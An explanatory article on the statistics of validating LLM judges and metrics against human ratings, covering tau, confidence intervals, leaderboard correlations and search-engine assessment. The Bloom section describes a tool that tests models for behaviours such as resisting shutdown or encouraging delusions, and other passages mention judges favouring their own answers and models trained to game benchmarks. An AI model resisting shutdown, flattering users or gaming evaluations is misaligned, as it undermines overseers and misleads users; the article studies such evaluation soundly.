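| Evaluator | Tau of the overall score | Comprehensiveness | Insight | Instruction following | Readability | Average of the four taus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLIR | 0.559 | 0.536 | 0.549 | 0.420 | 0.277 | 0.445 |
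| ISLab | 0.556 | 0.494 | 0.482 | 0.401 | 0.252 | 0.407 |
| IITBHU | 0.479 | 0.446 | 0.514 | 0.325 | 0.361 | 0.412 |
| SCUNLP | 0.445 | 0.386 | 0.440 | 0.146 | 0.383 | 0.339 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.413 | 0.438 | 0.465 | 0.288 | 0.210 | 0.350 |

ISLab came second of eight teams by the tau of its overall score, and IITBHU came fifth. By the average of the four taus, IITBHU would be second, slightly ahead of ISLab. SCUNLP, which was best at readability, came sixth overall.

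RSLIR's tau for the overall score is higher than its tau on any single dimension. This is possible because combining several imperfect scores can cancel some of their errors. A contestant's overall tau therefore doesn't show its typical tau on a single dimension. RSLIR's tau for readability, for example, is only half its overall tau.

Ties also affect the ranking here. On comprehensiveness, GPT-4o mini has a higher tau-b than SCUNLP (0.438 against 0.386) but a lower pairwise accuracy (61.5% against 68.4%). SCUNLP scored about twenty criteria per report separately and combined the scores, which left no ties. GPT-4o mini's accuracy is well below the 72% that its tau would imply without ties, so it must have tied many pairs, which lowers accuracy more than tau-b.

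For comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following, annotators produced the human scores by checking and revising a language model's drafts. For readability, at least two people scored every report from scratch. The best contestant's tau was lowest on readability, at 0.383, compared with 0.420 to 0.549 on the other three dimensions. Readability may be harder to judge. But starting from a model's draft may also bring annotators' scores closer to those another model would give, which would inflate the other three figures. Asking people to score some of the reports without seeing the drafts would show how much of the difference the drafts explain.

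## How many systems and texts a correlation rests on

The top two contestants in AEOLLM-2 differed by only 0.003 in tau, and a different set of questions could easily have reversed their order. Every correlation with human ratings comes from a sample of systems and texts, and another sample would have given a somewhat different figure. The size of the difference depends mostly on the number of systems when a study ranks whole systems, and on the number of independent items when it compares single outputs.

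### The sampling error of tau

Suppose a judge's scores have nothing to do with quality. Its tau averages zero over many studies, but in any one study it will be somewhat above or below. For n items without ties, the standard deviation of tau is then

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

For the 16 systems in SummEval, the standard deviation of tau is √(74/2,160) = 0.185, so about one in 20 judges that rank systems at random will get a tau more than 0.36 from zero. For 46 systems, the standard deviation is √(194/18,630) = 0.102.

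| Systems | Pairs | Standard deviation of tau for a worthless judge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.491 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.289 |
| 16 | 120 | 0.185 |
| 46 | 1,035 | 0.102 |

The number of pairs makes tau look more precise than it is. If the 120 pairs were independent coin tosses, tau's standard deviation would be 0.09. But each system appears in 15 of the pairs, so misplacing one system can reverse many pairs. A judge that puts the best system last but ranks the other 15 correctly has a tau of 0.75 instead of 1.

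The formula above applies only when there is no association. For a judge that does agree with people to some extent, there is an approximate 95% interval, which assumes roughly normal scores:

tanh(arctanh(tau) ± 1.96 × √(0.437 / (n − 4)))

G-Eval's coherence score had a system-level tau of 0.65 with human coherence ratings, based on 17 systems. The interval runs from 0.39 to 0.81.

Rating more summaries from the same systems would do little to reduce the uncertainty in a system-level tau. Each system's score is an average over 100 articles, and once those averages are precise enough to settle the order of the systems, adding articles doesn't change tau. If a judge underrates one system because of its style, it will still do so with 10,000 articles. Finding out whether such errors are common requires more systems. Extra texts help more at item level, where every article adds another tau to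 the average.

### Resampling systems, texts or both

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, estimate intervals without assuming normal scores. (Daniel Deutsch also led the later work on ties.) They use the bootstrap, which treats the collected data as a stand-in for all the data that could have been collected. For 16 systems and 100 articles, it works like this:

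1. Draw 16 systems at random from the 16, putting each one back after drawing it. Some systems come up twice or more and others not at all, so a draw contains about ten different systems on average.
2. Draw 100 articles in the same way.
3. Take the human and the automatic scores for the drawn systems on the drawn articles, and compute the correlation.
4. Repeat this many times, and cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the correlations. The rest is the 95% interval.

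Leaving out the first step gives an interval for these particular systems on new articles, and leaving out the second gives one for new systems on these articles. A developer who uses a judge on new systems and new texts needs both steps.

To test the methods, Deutsch and colleagues split the systems and the articles in half, computed an interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. They did this 1,000 times on each of three datasets, using one metric's Pearson correlation. The table shows the system-level results, where the Fisher interval is the normal-theory formula for Pearson.

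| Method | TAC'08: 58 systems, 48 inputs | SummEval: 16 systems, 100 inputs | Third dataset: 25 systems, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher interval | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Resampling inputs only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resampling systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resampling both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

They take 95% as the target and recommend resampling both systems and inputs. That target is arguably too high, because the correlation in the other half has sampling error of its own. A correct 95% interval would contain the true correlation 95% of the time, but the other half's correlation only about 83% of the time. Measured against 83%, resampling both is somewhat cautious on two of the datasets, and resampling systems alone is nearly right. Resampling only the inputs gives intervals that are too narrow against either target, which confirms that most of the uncertainty comes from the systems.

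The resulting intervals are wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, the interval for system-level tau on SummEval is −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric might order anywhere from 46% to 92% of system pairs as people do. On TAC'08, which has fewer than half as many inputs but 58 systems, the interval is 0.49 to 0.74. Deutsch and colleagues doubt that the true value is near either end of the SummEval interval, but such a value is consistent with the data.

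### What more texts can do

More texts do help when systems are too close for 100 articles to settle their order. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022; a different team from G-Eval's) introduced a larger dataset, RoSE. Its three test sets have 500 texts each. One news collection covers 12 systems, while another news collection and a set of chat dialogues cover 8 each. Annotators checked which facts in a reference summary also appeared in the system's summary, so the score is the share of facts found rather than a mark they chose.

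The team then estimated statistical power, the probability of finding a significant difference when one exists. They drew many samples of a given size from their own ratings and counted how often a test found a significant difference between two systems. For systems whose ROUGE-1 recall differed by one to two points, power was about 0.20 with 100 texts and about 0.50 with 500. Researchers usually aim for 0.80. With the 50 to 100 texts typical at the time, a study could reach 0.80 only if the systems differed by more than five points. Of 39 papers from 2022 that included a human evaluation of summaries, none reported a power analysis.

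If the human ratings don't reliably show which of two systems is better, a judge's agreement with them on that pair is partly luck. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that the confidence intervals for system-level tau narrowed as they added texts, but stayed wide. The approximate formula gives an interval of 0.54 to 0.91 for ROUGE-1's tau of 0.79 on the 12 news systems.

Eight systems form 28 pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by 0.07. On the dialogues, ROUGE-2 had a tau of 1.00 and ROUGE-1 had 0.93, while on the second news collection ROUGE-1 led ROUGE-2 by 0.71 to 0.64. Each lead equals the effect of reversing one pair, even though it rests on 4,000 rated summaries.

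### Pearson 0.923, tau 0.564

With so few systems, two coefficients can also give very different impressions of the same data. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) compares BLEU with human scores for the systems in the 2017 WMT contest.

| Translation into English from | Systems | Pearson | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 4 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
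| Finnish | 6 | 0.903 | 0.867 |
| Russian | 9 | 0.912 | 0.778 |
| German | 11 | 0.923 | 0.564 |
| Chinese | 16 | 0.864 | 0.767 |

For German, BLEU put 12 of the 55 pairs of systems in the wrong order (a tau of 0.564), even though its Pearson correlation with the human ratings was 0.923, high enough to suggest that it could almost replace them. A few systems were probably clearly better or worse than the rest, which is enough for a high Pearson correlation, while BLEU often misordered the systems in between.

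Chance may account for part of the gap. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.923 corresponds to a tau of about 0.75. The approximate interval for the tau of 0.564 is 0.15 to 0.81, which includes 0.75. The interval for Pearson is narrower, at 0.72 to 0.98, but it depends on an assumption of normality that a few outlying systems would violate.

The perfect tau for Czech is weak evidence too. Four systems can be ordered in 24 ways, so a judge that ranked them at random would match the human order about 4% of the time. In a two-sided test, which also counts a complete reversal, even a perfect ranking of four systems is not significant at the usual 5% level. Wei advises using at least five systems.

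### Testing whether one judge is better than another

The confidence intervals for two judges' correlations can overlap even when one judge is reliably better. Researchers compare both judges with the same human ratings of the same outputs, so an unusual sample tends to raise both correlations or lower both. They must therefore test the difference between the correlations.

Deutsch and colleagues recommend a permutation test for comparing two metrics' correlations with human ratings. It works like the test in soft pairwise accuracy, but swaps the scores of two metrics instead of two systems. The test puts both metrics on the same scale, swaps their scores for each summary with probability one half, and recalculates the difference between the two correlations.

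To see how often tests detect a real difference, the researchers weakened ROUGE-1 by applying it to only a random part of each summary, and compared it with the intact version. On SummEval, the permutation test detected the difference most often. At system level, a bootstrap test almost never did, and neither did Williams' test, which translation researchers had long used. Williams' test works better when correlations are high. It found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics in a translation contest where correlations averaged 0.9, but only 3 after the researchers lowered the average to 0.6.

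However, the permutation test may report too many significant differences. Over 100 articles, the random swaps largely cancel out, so both shuffled metrics have almost the same average for each system. The test therefore mainly measures noise from the texts, and a significant result may not carry over to other systems, although Deutsch and colleagues expect it to. Even with this test, only two of the metrics they examined, QAEval and BERTScore, stood out at system level on SummEval and TAC'08. None of the others consistently beat every version of ROUGE.

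Many comparisons between metrics also remain unresolved at the level of single summaries. Braun, Vasilyev and colleagues (2021), in *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?*, drew 10,000 bootstrap samples from 1,700 SummEval summaries and called a pair of metrics resolved if the same one had the higher tau in at least 97.5% of the samples. They resolved 64% of pairs on relevance, 61% on coherence, 56% on consistency and 42% on fluency. They drew each summary independently, although every article has 17 of them. Drawing whole articles, with all their summaries, would probably have resolved fewer pairs.

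### Forty ratings of ten responses

The same problem is more serious in small studies. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge business advice written by a language model. To validate the judge, 16 managers rated the advice for ten scenarios from 1 to 5 on four dimensions: whether it respected the constraints, whether they agreed with it, how well it justified its recommendation and how easy it was to act on. The study counted the ten scenarios on four dimensions as 40 observations and reported a tau of 0.606 and a Spearman correlation of 0.715 between the judge and the managers' average, both with p below 0.001.

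There are only ten pieces of advice, though. A manager who finds a recommendation foolish will probably mark it down for agreement and for justification, and the judge may do the same. The second rating then repeats part of the first. For an average of clustered ratings, statisticians often estimate the effective number of observations as

effective n = 40 / (1 + 3c)

where c is the correlation between ratings of the same response. If c is 0, there are 40 observations, if it is 0.5 there are 16, and if it is 1 there are ten. The formula is only a rough guide for tau, but the extremes are informative.

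| | 40 independent observations | 10 independent observations |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate interval for a tau of 0.606 | 0.45 to 0.73 | 0.17 to 0.84 |
| Approximate p-value | below 0.001 | 0.015 |

The judge's agreement with the managers is probably real in either case, but the study cannot say whether it is weak or strong.

Pooling the dimensions also changes what tau measures. Of the 780 pairs among 40 ratings, only 180 compare two responses on the same dimension. The other 600 compare ratings across dimensions, such as one response's justification with another's ease of action, which nobody needs to compare. Pooling did not obviously inflate the judge's correlation with human ratings. Its Spearman correlations on the separate dimensions were 0.915, 0.898, 0.700 and 0.530, which average slightly more than the pooled figure. With ten responses per dimension, even the highest and lowest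 correlations have overlapping intervals (0.59 to 0.98 and −0.20 to 0.88).

Ozturk Birim and colleagues also point out that pairs of managers' ratings correlated at 0.158 on average, far below the judge's 0.715. This comparison favours the judge, because its scores were compared with the average of 16 managers, which is much less noisy than one manager's ratings. If the managers were all equally reliable, one manager's ratings would correlate at roughly 0.34 with the average of the other 15.

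A bootstrap can handle clustered data if it resamples whole clusters. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which tests judges of spoken conversations, resamples whole sessions, which keeps each session's ratings on all eight dimensions together. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) resamples source articles or other natural clusters instead of single judge calls, and gives no interval for system-level tau on a benchmark with only four systems. In *FindLink* (2026), a paper on assessing links between scientific ideas, people and a judge scored 12 systems on 24 questions. The Pearson correlation was 0.958, with an interval of 0.854 to 0.989 based on the 12 systems.

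### Bloom, a safety evaluation validated on 40 transcripts

Validation sets are also small in AI safety, where labelling a single item can mean reading a long conversation. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic released a tool that tests how often a model shows a given behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions or resisting being shut down. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes how one language model invents scenarios and plays them out with the model under test. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

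To validate the judge, the team hand-labelled 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had several models score them. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. For normally distributed scores, a Spearman correlation of 0.86 corresponds to a tau of about 0.67, which means the model and the humans order about 84% of transcript pairs the same way.

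An approximate interval for Spearman's rho is

tanh(arctanh(rho) ± 1.96 × √((1 + rho²/2) / (n − 3)))

With 40 transcripts, this gives an interval of 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus 4.1 and 0.54 to 0.87 for Sonnet 4.5. Narrowing the Opus 4.1 interval to about 0.05 on either side would take roughly 150 transcripts. Transcripts of the same behaviour may also resemble one another. If they were so alike that only the 12 behaviours counted as independent, the Opus 4.1 interval would widen to between 0.48 and 0.97.

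These intervals cover only sampling error, and several of the team's choices may have raised the correlations. The team picked transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which makes them easier to rank than a random sample in which most transcripts score low. They also named Opus 4.1 the best of 11 judges (12, according to the appendix) using the same 40 transcripts, and the winner of such a comparison usually scores high partly by luck. Gupta and colleagues say that the two Claude models probably did best partly because the team had refined the prompts on those models' mistakes. But the team finished the prompts before labelling the 40 transcripts, so they did not tune the judge to the test set.

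*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which accompanies *evalstats*, a statistical package for small evaluations, recommends tuning a judge on separate data, as the Bloom team did, and choosing the items for human labelling completely at random, which the team did not do. By its standard, a judge is too poor to use if its squared correlation with human ratings is below 0.2 (a correlation below about 0.45). Opus 4.1's correlation is above that limit even at the bottom of its widest interval.

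Forty transcripts are therefore enough to show that Opus 4.1 is a usable judge overall, but three or four per behaviour are too few to show how well it judges any one of them. This matters because Bloom's published results are for single behaviours. A judge could be excellent on flattery and poor on sabotage without much effect on the overall correlation of 0.86.

The team also tested Bloom without relying on the 40 labels. They instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, hid the instructions from the judge, and compared the scores with those of the same models without instructions, using 50 transcripts for each version. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the uninstructed model promoted itself about as often. This experiment tests the whole tool on many more transcripts, but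 it shows only that the judge can recognise behaviour that a model was told to display, which may be more blatant than behaviour that arises on its own.

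## Chatbot leaderboards: high correlation overall, low correlation between similar models

The benchmarks that rank chatbots have much larger samples than Bloom's 40 transcripts. Their developers can compare a benchmark's ranking of dozens of models with a human ranking built from millions of votes, and they report correlations of up to 0.98. But those models range from weak to excellent, while model developers mostly use the benchmarks to compare models that are nearly equal. The benchmarks agree with people far less often on such pairs.

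### Chatbot Arena and its automatic substitutes

Chatbot Arena is a website where a user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. By June 2026 Arena (2026), the company that runs it, had collected more than 82 million votes. The Bradley–Terry model turns votes into a ranking by giving every chatbot a score s such that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

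The published ratings adjust this scale so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds that people prefer the higher-rated model. With a 40-point lead, people prefer it about 56% of the time.

Collecting votes takes time, so developers use automatic benchmarks while training a model. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed reference model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

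The judge prefers long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told the reference model itself to be concise or detailed, and its win rate against its own standard answers moved between 22.9% and 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(tested model preferred) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

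The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, and the instruction term depends on the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the reference model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

The other benchmarks differ in their prompts and in what they compare:

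- Arena-Hard uses 500 demanding prompts that a language model picked from 200,000 typed by Arena users. As Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the judge first writes its own answer, then rates on a five-point scale whether it prefers the tested model or an older GPT-4. It does this twice, with the answers in both orders.
- WildBench has 1,024 prompts and compares each model with three reference models of different strength, then averages the results.
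- MT-bench has no reference model. GPT-4 marks each answer out of 10.
- MixEval draws questions with known answers from existing benchmarks, choosing those that resemble what users ask. It measures correctness, so no judge has to weigh up the quality of an answer.

Developers validate such a benchmark by correlating its ranking of models with Chatbot Arena's ranking of the same models. Dubois and colleagues did this with 38 models and found that length control raised Spearman's correlation from 0.94 to 0.98.

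But Arena publishes several rankings, and the choice between them matters. Li and colleagues compared three benchmarks with two of these rankings, using the same 20 models. One ranking covers all votes in English, while the other covers only hard prompts and adjusts for style, such as answer length and formatting.

| Benchmark | Spearman, all English votes | Tau | Spearman, hard prompts, style-adjusted | Tau |
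|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.932 | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0.853 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.919 | 0.779 | 0.881 | 0.705 |
| MT-bench | 0.899 | 0.642 | 0.907 | 0.779 |

AlpacaEval correlates better than MT-bench with the first ranking but worse with the second. Applying the same style adjustment to Arena-Hard's own scores raises their Spearman correlation with the second ranking to 0.986, the figure in the paper's abstract.

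### Easy pairs

Tau counts every pair of systems, including those so far apart that any reasonable judge would order them correctly. Suppose six chatbots have win rates of 60, 59, 40, 39, 20 and 19. Of the 15 pairs, 12 are at least 19 points apart. A judge that orders these 12 as people do can reverse all three close pairs and still have a respectable-looking tau of (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) raised this problem for summaries in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, and proposed computing tau-b only on pairs of systems whose automatic scores differ by less than a chosen margin. In the six-chatbot example, tau within a margin of 2 points is −1. To choose a realistic margin, Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent summarisation papers and found that new systems typically improved on older ones by 0.5 points of ROUGE-1.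 With that margin, ROUGE-1's tau on SummEval fell from 0.45 to 0.08. The margin covers a fifth of the 120 pairs, so 0.08 corresponds to about 13 pairs in the human order and 11 reversed. On a second dataset, tau fell from 0.73 to 0. The same problem occurs in research on search engines, where *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding more, and more varied, systems can inflate the correlation.

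### Pairs within two points

In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to chatbot benchmarks. They matched the models in the published scores with those on Chatbot Arena, then computed tau for all pairs and for pairs within several margins. They also estimated that recent papers typically report an improvement of 2 points on most of the benchmarks and 0.5 on MT-bench. The results below are converted into the share of pairs that each benchmark ranks in the same order as humans, assuming no ties. The margin for WildBench is 10 because it has too few close pairs.

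| Benchmark | Tau, all pairs | Share | Margin | Tau within margin | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 93% | 2 | 0.196 | 60% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 91% | 2 | 0.319 | 66% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 89% | 2 | 0.207 | 60% |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 90% | 2 | 0.384 | 69% |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 93% | 2 | 0.076 | 54% |
| MT-bench | 0.788 | 89% | 0.5 | 0.349 | 67% |
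| WildBench | 0.824 | 91% | 10 | 0.440 | 72% |

Length-controlled AlpacaEval matters most because, according to Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of recent papers on training models from preferences rely on AlpacaEval alone. It has the highest tau in the table over all pairs, but when two models are within 2 points of each other, it orders them as Arena users do only about 60% of the time. MixEval shows a similar drop even though it checks answers against a key, so the problem is not specific to LLM judges.

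### The choice of reference model

A benchmark that compares every model with one reference can lose information even if the judge makes no mistakes. If the reference is much better than two models, it beats both on almost every prompt. Both then have win rates near zero, and the benchmark can't show which is better.

Xu and colleagues first looked for this effect in human votes. They took the votes involving one reference model from a public set of 55,000 Arena votes, ranked the other models by their win rates against it, and compared that ranking with the official one. They did this for ten reference models, and tau ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. The lowest value came from GPT-4-1106, AlpacaEval's reference model, which was the best of the ten at separating the top quarter of chatbots but worse than the others at separating lower-ranked ones.

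Part of the low correlation must come from noise. GPT-4-1106 appears in 7,387 of these votes, more than any other model, but that averages only about 120 votes per possible opponent.

The researchers then reran AlpacaEval on 46 models with 20 different references. Over all pairs of models, tau ranged from 0.67 to 0.79 depending on the reference. For pairs within 2 points of each other, tau was low with every reference. When the researchers grouped the references into four tiers by strength, the average tau for these close pairs was between −0.01 and 0.14 in each tier. Drawing a random reference for each prompt, at the same total cost, did not help either.

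WildBench's three references seem to work better when averaged. For pairs of models within 2 points of each other, tau was −0.33, 0 and −0.43 with the single references and 0.455 with their average. Xu and colleagues credit the averaging for this improvement, but their published scores for the 21 models include only 11 such pairs. Eight are in the human order and three are reversed. If two of the eight had also been reversed, tau would have been 0.09.

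### Is the drop a weakness of the judges?

Correlations fall when researchers calculate them only among similar items. Height predicts weight fairly well, but not among people whose heights differ by less than a centimetre. Tau would therefore drop among similar models even if a judge's errors were no larger for them than for very different models.

A calculation shows how large a drop to expect. If the benchmark's scores and the Arena ratings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, a pair of models whose scores differ by x standard deviations is in the human order with probability

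Φ(r × x / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tau of 0.869 corresponds to an r of 0.979. The standard deviation of the scores is about 12 points, judging by the AlpacaEval win rates of the 20 reference models. Averaging the probability over all pairs within a margin gives the expected tau.

| Margin for length-controlled AlpacaEval | Expected tau | Measured tau |
|---|---|---|
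| 2 points | 0.22 | 0.196 |
| 5 points | 0.48 | 0.517 |
| 10 points | 0.71 | 0.730 |

The low tau between similar models is almost exactly what the high overall tau implies, although the normal distribution and the 12 points are rough assumptions. AlpacaEval's errors stay about the same size when models are similar, but the differences in quality are small enough for those errors to hide them.

The 60% figure for pairs within 2 points somewhat understates the reliability of a 2-point lead, because it includes pairs that differ by as little as a tenth of a point. Under the formula, a lead of 1 point would match the human order about 61% of the time, a lead of exactly 2 points 71%, and a lead of 5 points 92%. Deutsch and colleagues' definition also allows a lower limit, which would exclude the closest pairs but leave even fewer to compare.

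Human votes are uncertain too, but this cannot explain the whole drop. In Li and colleagues' set of 20 models, the confidence intervals of the Arena ratings overlap for 14% of pairs. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) excluded every pair with overlapping intervals and measured the margin between models in human ratings instead of benchmark scores. In its test of 18 models and 12 judges, agreement still fell sharply for almost every judge as the margin narrowed. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau dropped by about 0.25 for models roughly 40 rating points apart.

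The small number of pairs is a more serious problem for the exact figures. MixEval-Hard's tau is −1 for models within 0.3 points of each other, −0.6 within 0.5 and −0.25 within 1. A benchmark that orders 93% of all pairs correctly is unlikely to reverse every close one, so these values almost certainly come from a handful of pairs. Tau's sampling error is large even with many more pairs, so differences between benchmarks at small margins, such as 0.196 against 0.319 for the two versions of AlpacaEval, may be due to chance.

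Even if all three objections are right, a lead of a point or two on these benchmarks is weak evidence that people would prefer the new model, despite a correlation of 0.98 over the whole leaderboard. It is still some evidence, and Deutsch and colleagues point out that if researchers keep following small gains that are right slightly more often than wrong, systems will improve on average.

It is less clear whether the warning applies to two versions of the same model, the comparison developers make most often. The close pairs on a leaderboard mostly come from different companies. Two versions of one model share much of their style, so a judge's bias toward that style would raise both scores and cancel out. But if a developer has trained the newer version to score well on the benchmark, for example by writing longer answers, the judge could favour it for reasons that people don't share. Settling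 this would require human votes on such pairs.

### JuStRank, a test of judges as rankers

Most tests of judges measure whether they pick the better of two answers. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested how well judges rank whole systems. They had 63 chatbots answer Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and scored the answers with eight reward models (models trained to predict human preferences) and ten general language models. They prompted each general model in four ways, such as asking for a mark out of 100 or a grade from "very bad" to "very good", which made 48 judges in total. They compared the judges' rankings of the chatbots with Arena's ranking for hard English prompts.

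The best judge, Qwen2.5-72B with verbal grades, reached a tau of 0.83, which means it ordered about 92% of system pairs the same way as the human ranking. Reward models with only 8 billion parameters reached up to 0.82. How the judge was asked for a score mattered nearly as much as which model was used. Judges that were better at picking the better of two answers on an existing benchmark were not always better at ranking systems.

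This is possible because a judge's ranking depends on how its errors are distributed as well as how many it makes. Random errors mostly cancel out over 500 prompts, but a bias towards one chatbot does not. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They underrated an older GPT-4, which was 27th on Arena but had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Judges with larger biases of this kind tended to have a lower tau (the correlation was −0.56).

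Many judges also exaggerated differences between models. Where people preferred the stronger model in about 80% of comparisons, one Llama judge often preferred it in more than 90%. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness, and more decisive judges tended to have a higher tau. Decisiveness can help developers, because a decisive judge needs fewer prompts to detect a real difference. But its win rates overstate how often people would prefer the stronger model.

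JuStRank's judges and Arena's voters saw different prompts and answers, because Arena had not published the texts behind its ranking. So some of the disagreement may come from the prompts rather than the judges.

### Judges against Arena votes in 2026

More recent studies avoid this by giving judges the same answers that people voted on. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used 4,000 Arena votes on nine models from 2025 and had five current judges compare each pair of answers in both orders. They had preregistered a prediction that the judges' median tau with the human ranking would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

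| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau | Pairs in the human order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 21 |

The kappas are low partly because the judges could declare ties but Han and Kim had left out all tied votes, so a judge's tie never matched a vote. GPT-6 Luna may have done poorly because its reasoning was switched off.

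In 23 of the 33 pairs of models that had met directly, voters significantly preferred one model. Flash-Lite and Haiku each agreed with the voters on 22 of the 23. This is much better than AlpacaEval's 60% on pairs within 2 points, but the two figures are not comparable. With about 120 votes per pair, a preference is significant only if one model wins about 59% or more of the votes, so the ten excluded pairs include the closest contests.

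The larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small one did. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of the nine models, while voters put it seventh. This may be favouritism, since Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Another possibility, which Han and Kim raise but did not test, is that the larger models give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do. In that case, the larger models would be better judges despite their lower tau.

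The same doubt applies to every correlation with Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues call the site a "silver standard" because its users may reward surface features over qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. Arena has since added a leaderboard that also accounts for factual accuracy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge two 2025 critiques of the votes' reliability, but reply that most of their data predate June 2023 and so avoid some of the problems. That can't be right, since their main comparison uses the May 2024 leaderboard and their sample of votes includes GPT-4-1106, which came out in November 2023.

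Single votes are also noisy. Han and Kim cite Arena's analysis of 1,460 votes from 2026, in which twelve judges compared the same answers as the voters. Even when all twelve judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Either the judges share a bias, or many voters choose carelessly or by personal taste. Han and Kim's results suggest that noise in the votes explains much of the disagreement. Their three cheaper judges all contradicted the voter on 15.8% of the votes where none of them declared a tie. But on the 23 pairs of models, where the noise in single votes averages out, all three reached the same wrong conclusion only once.

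In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which automatically gives a new model provisional ratings while human votes accumulate. Anyone who validates a judge against the leaderboard now has to check that the ratings they use as the human standard come from votes.

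## Search engines: when only the top of the ranking matters

In search engine research, LLM judges have begun to replace the paid human assessors whose labels set the standard for which documents answer a query. Researchers justify this by ranking search systems twice, once with human labels and once with the model's, and reporting the tau between the two rankings, which is often close to 0.9. But people who compare search systems mostly want to know which ones are best, and tau gives a mistake at the top of the ranking the same weight as one at the bottom.

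### Test collections and the 0.9 convention

A test collection consists of documents, search queries and labels that mark which documents are relevant to which query. Many of the standard collections come from TREC, a yearly evaluation that the US standards institute NIST organises. It works like this:

1. Each team runs its search system on all the queries, which TREC calls topics, and submits the ranked results. One system's results for all topics are a run.
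2. The organisers pool the top documents from every run, for example the first 20. They treat documents outside the pool as not relevant.
3. An assessor reads each document in the pool and grades it, in recent years from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (devoted to answering it).
4. A program scores every run on every topic, averages the scores and ranks the runs. One common score, nDCG@20, adds up the grades of the first 20 documents, with less weight for lower positions, and divides by the highest possible total.

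The third step usually takes six contractors two to four weeks, according to Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). To test whether an LLM judge can do this step instead, researchers carry out the last two steps once with human labels and once with LLM labels, then compute tau between the two rankings of runs.

The convention that a tau of 0.9 is good enough predates LLM judges. It goes back to research on whether it matters who labels the documents. NIST had three independent sets of human labels for each of 48 topics, and ranked the same runs using different combinations of them. The assessors often disagreed about single documents, but NIST reported a mean tau of 0.938 between the rankings. (A later review of such studies gives 0.890.) Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, concluded that comparisons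 between systems are stable even when assessors differ substantially. A strict assessor lowers every run's score, and many other disagreements cancel out over dozens of topics.

Researchers came to treat two rankings with a tau of at least 0.9 as "effectively equivalent". Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, trace this convention to a 2001 paper by Voorhees. Ferro (2017), in *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*, adds that a tau below 0.8 means the ranking has changed noticeably. An LLM judge that reaches 0.9 therefore changes the ranking about as little as a change of human assessor did in the NIST experiment.

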